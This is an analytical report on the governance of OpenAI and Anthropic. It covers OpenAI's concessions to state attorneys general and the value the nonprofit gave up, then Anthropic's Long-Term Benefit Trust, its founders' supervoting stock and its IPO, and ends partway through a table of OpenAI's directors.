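The restructuring agreements set out what OpenAI promised in return for the attorneys general not objecting. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the California memorandum. Delaware's statement has counterparts to 18 of them, and the other two concern California's own interests. The 20 concessions fall into six groups.

| Function | What OpenAI agreed | California paragraphs | Delaware paragraphs |
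|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and must approve six kinds of change | 2, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Mission and duties | The company and the Foundation share one mission; the company publishes the OpenAI Charter, its principles for carrying out that mission; Foundation directors owe duties to the mission and the public; the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |
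| Safety | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues; the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the Foundation and has an effective right of approval; its chair stays off the company's board but can observe; it can halt releases; OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Boards and conflicts | A second director serves only the Foundation within a year; most of the company's directors are independent; the company has conflict policies and three independent committees; dual directors take annual training | 14, 15, 16, 21 | 12, 13, 14, 19 |
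| Resources and location | Both headquarters stay in California; the company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | 1, 13 | 11 |
| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission; leaders meet the attorneys general regularly; the Foundation gives notice of major changes | 17, 18, 19 | 15, 16, 17 |

Some of these promises add little. Foundation directors already owed duties to the mission, and a promise to "continue to undertake measures" for teenagers sets no standard. The headquarters promise is subject to the directors' fiduciary duties. The annual public report, however, goes beyond Delaware law, which does not require PBCs to report to the public.

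The approval rights are more substantial. OpenAI Group PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs consent to create most other kinds of stock that can vote for directors, except Class B stock used in acquisitions. Finally, it needs consent for changes to the charter or bylaws that would particularly harm the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise". That wording extends the right to changes made through a merger, on which the preferred stockholders in *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* had no vote.

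All six approval rights last only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock, and under the memorandum the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up that stock. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the Foundation to give it up. The Foundation would probably have to notify California first, because it must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in Class N rights.

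The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, and neither does California's existing 20-day rule for charities. The memorandum does strengthen the attorney general's position in smaller ways. The notice must contain all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can also hire experts to study the transaction at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone, although a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it.

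The safety provisions apply to fewer decisions but give directors less discretion. Not For Private Gain describes the mission-only rule as the most important concession, because it excludes stockholders' interests where they are most likely to conflict with the public's. It also describes as valuable the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, which OpenAI had given the committee before the deal.

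### What the nonprofit's old claim was worth

The nonprofit gave up its unusual right to all profits above the caps. Let C be the most that all the capped claims could receive in total, and V the total value that the company eventually produces. When V is larger than C, the old claim would give the nonprofit V − C, while its new stock gives it 0.26V. The old claim is worth more when V − C > 0.26V, or V > C/0.74.

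OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its caps, so outsiders do not know C. If C was $1 trillion, the two claims would be equal when the company is worth about $1.35 trillion.

| Company's final value (V) | Old claim, with C at $1 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
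| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The result depends heavily on C. Mowshowitz cited the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion, which would put the break-even value at $368 billion. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, the old claim would have been worth $228 billion, or $98 billion more than the stock that replaced it. Mowshowitz thought Levine's estimate was too low even when Levine made it, and OpenAI had raised more money since. He still put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, and thought one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion.

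OpenAI's market valuation does not settle the question either. In April 2026, Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) gave a reported figure of $852 billion, well below $1.35 trillion. But a valuation averages over many possible futures, and the old claim paid out only in the best of them, so the nonprofit gave up more if OpenAI's future was more uncertain. If OpenAI were certain to end up worth exactly $1 trillion, the old claim would be worth nothing and the new stake $260 billion. If it instead had a 90% chance of ending up worth $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of reaching $5.5 trillion, its average value would still be $1 trillion and the new stake's $260 billion, but the old claim would be worth $450 billion on average.

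The formula leaves out several things, and they do not all favour the same side:

- **New investment.** When OpenAI sells more stock, the Foundation's percentage falls. With a 20% stake, the break-even value would be $1.25 trillion, although the sale also brings in money that may raise V. Under the old structure, new investors would have added to C. Another $50 billion with returns capped at ten times would have raised C from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and the break-even value to about $2 trillion.
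- **The warrant.** If OpenAI issued no more shares, the price would reach ten times its starting level at a company value of about $5 trillion. At that point the old claim is $2.7 trillion ahead, or 54% of the company, while the warrant is only beginning to pay. It would need extremely generous terms to close the gap.
- **The nonprofit's capped stake.** It had received a limited stake of its own in 2019 in exchange for assets, reportedly about 2% by 2023. That made the old claim worth something even when V was below C.
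- **Timing.** The old claim would have paid nothing until profits had exceeded the caps, perhaps decades later, and OpenAI was free to reinvest its profits. The Foundation may be able to sell stock much sooner.

The formula also assumes that V would be the same under both structures, which OpenAI disputes. If the old structure would have produced a company worth $1.4 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $400 billion. The deal then leaves the nonprofit better off if the new structure produces a company worth more than $1.54 trillion, or 10% more. If the old structure would have produced a company worth $3 trillion, the new one would have to produce one worth about $7.7 trillion for the nonprofit to do as well. The financial case for the deal is therefore good if OpenAI becomes a successful but ordinary technology giant, and poor if it makes anything like the profits that the caps were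 meant to share.

### What the board knew about the price

In December 2024 the board said independent financial advisers would determine a fair valuation for the nonprofit's shares. In May 2025 Altman wrote of a stake "supported by" such advisers, and after the closing OpenAI said they had "advised" the nonprofit's directors. The change in wording may mean nothing. OpenAI did not name the advisers in these announcements or explain how they had valued the nonprofit's old claim. It described a unanimous board vote but did not mention a special committee.

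The attorneys general saw more information about the deal than the public did. OpenAI represented to California that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The California Attorney General relied on that statement and agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired her own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. Moelis's analysis is better evidence of fairness than that of the company's advisers, because its client was not a party to the deal. But Jennings did not publish the bank's valuation when she announced her decision. An attorney general may also decline to sue over a price she considers acceptable, even if she does not think it is the best available.

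The nonprofit's share increased during the negotiations. The $30 billion reported in January 2025 was about 19% of OpenAI's valuation the previous October, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money that January. The same percentages of the closing valuation would have been worth between $44 billion and $96 billion, but the nonprofit received $130 billion. The public record does not show how much of the gain was negotiated by the nonprofit's own directors and how much by the two states.

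Musk later asked a federal court to undo the conversion and award the nonprofit as much as $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so the conversion stands.

### Did OpenAI need to lift the caps?

OpenAI's best argument for the deal is that a nonprofit can do little for its mission if the company it controls has fallen behind. Its lawyers pointed out that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on capital for AI in 2025 and that Google had committed $75 billion. On this argument, if OpenAI could not raise similar sums, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI first.

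Mowshowitz accepted that future investors might need uncapped stock, but saw no reason to lift the caps on earlier investments, including Microsoft's. He also dismissed the fear that investors would demand refunds if the conversion failed, because those who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would hardly want their money back when the company was valued at $500 billion.

Mowshowitz is probably right about refunds, but OpenAI had more to fear from investors refusing to join the next funding round. It also needed Microsoft's cooperation, and he acknowledged that Microsoft gave up several ways of obstructing the company, possibly including an objection to the conversion. These are reasons to offer existing investors ordinary stock, but they do not show how much to offer. An investor whose capped claim was worth $8 billion could have exchanged it for $8 billion of uncapped shares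 at no cost to the nonprofit. Whether earlier investors received more than their capped claims were worth depends on the valuation, which OpenAI has kept private.

### A richer foundation

Supporters of the deal can point out that the OpenAI Foundation reported net assets of $14.0 million at the end of 2024, down from $21.1 million a year earlier. When the deal closed, the Foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers technical protection against AI's risks. Mowshowitz, who called the transaction a theft, agreed that this was enough money to matter if the Foundation spent it soon.

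The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is still unrealized. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion and noted that the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year. That minimum is about 0.5% of its wealth, whereas private foundations must spend about 5% a year. A foundation that expects AGI soon has little reason to save for later, so slow spending weakens the argument that it needed the money before AGI arrived.

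Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to the deal on different grounds. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written when the proposed stake was $100 billion, urged both officials to reject the proposal. It argued that OpenAI's organisations had together functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. A larger stake does not resolve that complaint if the same people decide how to spend it. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of California nonprofits critical of OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

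### How much control the nonprofit kept

How people judge the control terms depends largely on what they compare them with. The terms are better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, because it won back the right to choose the directors and a veto on releasing models, and two attorneys general will continue their supervision. Mowshowitz compared those who celebrated this to a mugging victim who talks the mugger down to half the money and calls it a win.

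The nonprofit lost a good deal of the power it had under the 2019 structure. Its board used to manage the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive directly. The Foundation's board can only replace the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, who decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Mowshowitz warned that this extra step could matter in an emergency. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built, and Microsoft's rights had excluded AGI. Under those terms, OpenAI could have kept AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. Not For Private Gain called their disappearance "a poignant loss", but recognised that they would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

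However, the old powers were less useful than they looked. The board used the strongest one in November 2023 and reversed its decision within four days. Mowshowitz accepted that the earlier arrangement could not have lasted after that, and judged the new control rights about as good as anyone could expect from a conversion to a PBC. He wrote that these rights, if they hold, matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits.

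When the conversion closed, Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told reporters that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has since testified that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, which is some evidence against such a broad claim. Weissman worried more that the Foundation would behave like an ordinary corporate foundation and serve the company's interests. The large overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's makes that concern hard to dismiss.

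Mowshowitz feared that a nonprofit that gives up its financial rights will later face pressure to give up control too. A stock market listing would be an obvious occasion for that pressure. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to proceed. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing.

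## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its stock market listing

A stock market listing has not yet tested the powers of OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) kept the right to elect four of the seven directors. The listing also gave the company's seven co-founders a majority of the votes on almost all other stockholder decisions. The trust's power now depends largely on who can overrule it.

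### What the trust can and cannot do

Anthropic created the LTBT with rare, extreme events in mind. In its 2023 post on the trust, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if that means a rival reaches the market first.

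The trustees' Class T stock lets them elect and remove directors but gives them no vote on other stockholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company's leaders, but otherwise they act by choosing directors.

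If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order the company to stop. They could raise the matter with the directors and, if nothing happened, replace up to four of them. Four new directors could outvote the other three. Replacing them might take only days if the trustees had candidates ready. However, the new directors would owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trust, and could side with management after studying the evidence.

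The trustees also have to learn of a problem in time to act. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. These included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. A right to notice is weaker than the power to block important decisions, which Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* story, attributed to the trust. To block a decision, the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can refuse its written consent to six kinds of change.

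### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trustee who loses the others' support can lose the seat within a year without being removed. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, it said the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has some influence over who supervises it, but no vote.

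Trustees hold no Anthropic stock, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they can have others. In August 2026, Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees who might want such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers they are supposed to check, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

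Because the LTBT is a purpose trust, it has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for neglecting their interests. Morley and colleagues explained that the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Members of the public have no such right. If the trustees became lax about safety, the people entitled to complain would mostly be investors in the company.

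### The trust's record

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow in stages, depending on time and how much money the company had raised, and reach a majority of the board within four years.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The two trustees who had worked closely on risks from advanced technology soon left. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a US government post in AI safety, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. That left three trustees until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025.

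The trustees were also slow to fill the board. They elected their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and their second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not mention who had appointed him, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. The election of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, on April 14, 2026 gave the trust four of the seven directors, about two and a half years after Anthropic announced the trust and within the promised four years.

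The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, probably because of a conflict of interest. His departure left six directors, three of them elected by the trust. His seat was still empty in early October, when Anthropic was preparing the largest change of structure in its history. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that split between the trust's directors and the other three. Nobody has reported such a split, and directors do not necessarily vote with the people who elected them. Still, the trustees were responsible for filling the seat, and loops urged them to do so promptly.

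The trust also had vacancies during these months. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. Cuéllar's departure in August left two seats open, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs filled one in October. By then Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. These appointments give little indication of how the trustees would behave in a serious dispute with management.

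### How Anthropic approved the listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US securities regulator on June 1, 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Its leaders had never had extra votes. In September, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

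The plan required amending the charter, which needed approval from both the board and the stockholders. Both must have approved it, because the founders' class was due to be created just before the listing closed. A private company does not have to publish how its stockholders voted. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who sat on the board, had a personal interest in the outcome because they stood to share control of the founders' class.

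Investors gave up more than the trust did. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, who were mostly investors, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and common stockholders elected the two Amodeis. Now all three seats are filled by a general vote in which the founders have a majority, so investors no longer have a director of their own. They presumably accepted this because a listing would let them sell their shares.

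Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) notes that on November 18 the company set the price at $83 a share, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Trading began the next day. By the time the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion. Vonk cites a press estimate that the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at that price, so the public investors had bought about 6% of it.

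### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
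| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

"General votes" here means votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. While Class F exists, a fund that owned 10% of all Class A shares would have 4.99% of those votes (10% of 49.9%). Issuing more Class A stock would divide the 49.9% among more shares without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

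Each founder also owns Class A stock, about 240 million shares according to Lichtenberg, worth nearly $20 billion at $83 a share. Together the seven hold roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still more than half of the general votes. Lichtenberg pointed out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how Class F votes.

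A shareholder can give shares away and keep the right to vote them. Rijo found two agreements filed with the prospectus in which charitable stockholders irrevocably give Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares.

Class N shares have no votes, but they become voting Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A partner such as Google therefore cannot vote its Class N shares, but someone who buys them can. Anthropic also set up a Public Benefit Fund for charitable purposes and gave it 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Lichtenberg put the fund's stake at about 5% of the company. Because its shares are nonvoting, the fund does not give the public any say in how Anthropic is run.

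Class E, the most unusual of the five classes, gives Anthropic's employees a formal vote on a few important matters, which OpenAI's employees did not have in 2023. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned the class as a tie-breaker on some corporate matters. Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor.

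### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They vote the Class F share as a group. If a majority of the continuing members cannot agree, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders.

Suppose three of the seven founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one is undecided. If 60% of the Class A votes favour it, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. A holder of 10% of Class A would then have as much influence as if Class F did not exist. This rule prevents a stalemate, but it gives the decision to the investors whose influence Class F was meant to limit. Founders who want to keep control therefore have a strong reason to settle their differences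 in private.

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, which means five have to leave. Class A holders will then control general votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that the board will also divide at that point into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Stockholders will vote on only one group each year.

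Such a staggered board slows down a takeover. If stockholders elected all seven directors, in groups of two, two and three, someone who bought most of the Class A stock could win at most three seats at the first annual meeting and would have to wait until the second to gain a majority. But while the trust elects four directors, a buyer cannot gain a majority. The staggered board therefore matters most if the trust has lost its power as well.

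Anthropic has planned for that possibility. According to KSL, even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That would be a weak substitute for the trust, because the balancing rule gives directors so much freedom and the new owner could choose directors who cared mainly about profit.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The trustees will then have to manage without the people who designed the arrangement, and Class A investors will have real voting power for the first time, though over only three seats.

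### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and described two ways to change it. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience of how the trust worked and more would be at stake.

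Anthropic did not publish the voting thresholds at the time. A 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted them from a charter on file in Delaware. The trust's stock could be changed with separate approval from the founders, from holders of half of the earliest series of preferred stock and from holders of 75% of the votes attached to the other preferred stock. It could also be changed with approval by 85% of all general votes. Rewriting the relevant parts of the charter also required approval from three-quarters of the board.

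These thresholds are the source of the 85% figure that people still repeat, but the charter has changed since then. Loops found no provision in the version in force in October 2026 for other stockholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

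The listing then changed who could put together a supermajority. The five classes that replaced the old structure do not include preferred stock, so the 2024 formula cannot apply in its original form. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement were still 85% of general votes. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The other stockholders together have 49.9%, so they could not reach 85%, or even a majority, without the founders.

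Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain Class E, which gives employees a separate vote on limited matters. His summary identifies the groups that matter but not the majority each would need. The trust agreement and charter that Anthropic filed with its prospectus determine those majorities for the listed company, and the 85% figure is not a reliable guide to them.

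If Mowshowitz is right, the override has moved from investors to insiders, so a fund manager who thinks the trust costs too much money now has to persuade the founders. In June, Fortune (2026) discussed a paper in which Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, treated the override as a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of Anthropic's investors. Fried still preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, but he did not think either had resolved the tension between mission and profit.

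The dismissal of Sam Altman suggests how an override might work. Suppose the directors elected by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, and most of the staff wanted him back. To bring Altman back, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's staff might be able to vote with the other founders to end the trust's power, without anyone having to resign. The board would have less time to explain itself, and there would be little doubt that the result was legal.

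Class E could also protect the trust. If the founders wanted to remove it to release a model faster, employees could withhold their votes. Employees understand the technology, and many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety. But most of them own stock, and voting to keep the trust might reduce the value of that stock. Employees who leave for a rival in protest lose their votes, so the most worried employees would have to stay to have any say.

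Charter amendments and mergers need the board's approval first, so the trust's directors, who are normally a majority, can block many indirect attempts to weaken the trust. That protection fails if the trust agreement allows the founders and employees to act without the board.

### Which documents are public

For most of its history, Anthropic's structure was hard to study because, unlike a nonprofit, it did not have to file annual public documents with the tax authorities. Willison (2026) traced its stated purpose through copies of its charters that the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. These documents did not include the trust agreement. Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Wall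 Street Journal* still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

The prospectus came with 33 exhibits. Rijo's inventory of them includes the charter and bylaws, the trust agreement, the agreement governing the founders' company, a stockholders' agreement and the two charities' voting agreements with Dario Amodei. These are now public, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

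Critics who complained that the trust's rules were secret have therefore largely got the disclosure they wanted, but the public could not read the trust agreement until October 26, after Anthropic had asked stockholders in September to approve the founders' votes. The inventory also omits the Voting Agreement, an older contract to which the trust was a party. Loops had worried that it might restrict whom the trust could elect. Such contracts usually end when a company lists its shares, but this one's terms would help explain how the trustees chose their first directors.

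The trustees' work is much less visible than their rules. Loops noted that the trust does not have to make public filings. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a promised annual series, closes with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use it to object in public, although the company publishes the report. Minutes of their meetings, or at least the reasons for each appointment, would be more useful for judging whether they are independent.

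### Does protection from investors help safety?

Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The case for Class F is clearest when caution costs money. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months and its share price fell by a third, a hedge fund could buy shares cheaply and campaign to replace the directors, promising to release the model. That could work at an ordinary listed company, but at Anthropic the fund could not win a single seat without the founders' support.

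This protects the company from the takeover pressure that Hart and Zingales blamed for amoral drift, but much less from pressure by employees and suppliers. Employees can now see the value of their shares every day, which may make them more sensitive to decisions that lower it. Suppliers can exert pressure without votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to pay for the equipment and has now bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google's purchase of stock brought in $10 billion but halved the further financing that Anthropic could request, from $20 billion to $10 billion. A company that needs this money every year has to keep its lenders confident, regardless of who elects its board.

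Investors paid more than the proposed price range, so the founders' control evidently did not alarm them too much. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter suggesting that such control need not hurt investors' returns. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. But the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept weak votes, so unequal votes may have had little to do with those returns.

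Investors' response to Anthropic matters for OpenAI too. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement with it. Investors have put more than $90 billion into Anthropic, so OpenAI will find it harder to argue that they refuse to back companies with unusual governance. It could reply that investors trust founders who own billions of dollars of stock more than they trust a nonprofit.

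### The founders' power

According to Kahn, critics complained that public shareholders would have little say over Anthropic's direction. This alone poses little safety risk, since many of those shareholders would probably want faster growth. The greater concern is that nobody outside the company can correct the founders if they are wrong. Investors sometimes favour caution, for instance when they fear lawsuits after an accident, and Class F protects the founders from cautious investors as well as impatient ones.

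The trust is supposed to provide that correction. It can do so against a chief executive who has lost his co-founders' confidence, because they would have no reason to protect him. It can probably also act when the founders are divided. It is weakest when all seven founders agree and have the staff's support, which is also when a mistaken belief that a model is safe would be hardest to challenge from inside the company.

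Anthropic answers that it needs to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There is a serious argument for this, because the trustees are part-time outsiders who choose their own successors. If they became careless, or fell under the influence of a government or a rival, an unbreakable trust would leave them in charge of one of the world's most powerful companies with no way to remove them. That could be more dangerous than a board controlled by investors.

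But people are most likely to try to use an override when the trust is working as intended. If the trustees block a profitable release, the founders and staff may disagree about the risk and sincerely conclude that the trustees have failed. Whether the override is a sensible precaution therefore depends on its details. One that required months of public notice would give trustees time to make their case to employees and regulators. If insiders could complete it over a weekend, the trustees might hesitate to use their power at all.

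### What the trustees know about AI

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. The four trustees serving in late October had distinguished careers in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics, but none had made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic's prospectus lists first among the kinds of expertise it intends trustees to have. Christiano, the founding trustee who knew the most about AI safety, left in April 2024.

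Supporters can reply that the trustees' job is to choose capable directors, notice when those directors are failing and withstand pressure from a rich and popular company, which they can do without assessing models themselves. Running the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis is good preparation for that job. Stubbs has also advised the US government on defence and technology, and has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI.

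This reply is more convincing for ordinary years than for emergencies. In an emergency, the company's researchers might tell the trustees that a model is safe while an outside evaluator tells them it is not. The trustees would have to decide within days whether to replace directors, and someone who had studied such evaluations would know which questions to ask. The trust's fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus, so the trustees could have added someone with that knowledge without replacing anyone.

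## Who sits on the board, and what difference it makes

Knowledge of AI safety would help directors judge whether a model is dangerous, but most of Anthropic's trustees lack it. Directors also need independence from management, no financial interests that could sway them, and enough time and staff to check what managers tell them, but few candidates have all of these.

### What could change a director's vote

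Independence from management matters most when the chief executive wants to go ahead despite objections. Suppose he tells the board that a model is ready for release, but one director has heard that the safety team disagrees. If she works for him or needs his support to keep her seat, she has a reason to stay quiet. An independent director can ask the head of the safety team to speak without the chief executive in the room. Three of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 were employees.

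A director can be independent of the chief executive and still lose money if the board chooses caution. If she owns $50 million of the company's stock and a delay would cut the share price by 10%, the delay would cost her $5 million. Directors' interests in other companies can have a similar effect. A director who owns part of a chip supplier gains when the developer trains larger models, and one who runs a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around one of the developer's models will not want that model withdrawn.

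Expertise affects which questions a director asks. Suppose managers report that a model refused 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A director who knows this will ask how persistent the testers were and after how many refusals the company blocks an account.

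Directors also have little time. Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors have found that directors of American public companies spend roughly 250 hours a year on each board, or about five hours a week. At an AI developer, directors have to use those hours for leases, lawsuits and executive pay as well as the test results for every new model. Directors without their own staff mostly read summaries written by the managers whose decisions they are supposed to check.

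Technical expertise and independence often conflict. People who understand the most advanced models have usually worked for a developer and may own its stock. A retired general or a former hospital executive may have fewer ties to the industry but need someone to explain the safety tests.

### The current directors

The OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that an advocacy campaign published a year after the recapitalization. Nine of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's board chooses its own members.

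| Director | Board | Background | Who chose them | Ties that might affect a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both OpenAI boards | Runs the software company Sierra | Settlement of November 2023 | Sierra is an OpenAI partner |
| Sam Altman | Both OpenAI boards | OpenAI's chief executive | Nonprofit's board, 2024 | Stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both OpenAI boards | Runs Quora | Nonprofit's earlier board | Stake in Cerebras, a chip supplier |
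| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both OpenAI boards | Physician; former head of the Gates Foundation | Nonprofit's board, 2024 | None prominent |
| Nicole Seligman | Both OpenAI boards | Former general counsel of Sony | Nonprofit's board, 2024 | None prominent |
| Paul Nakasone | Both OpenAI boards | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Nonprofit's board, 2024 | None prominent |
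| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both OpenAI boards | Leads an infrastructure investment firm | Nonprofit's board, 2025 | His firm invests in data centres |
| David Vélez | Both OpenAI boards | Founded and runs Nubank | Foundation's board, July 2026 | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Both OpenAI boards | Runs the bank BNY | Foundation's board, July 2026 | BNY is a customer |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Nonprofit's board, 2024 | Co-founded a company that tests AI models |
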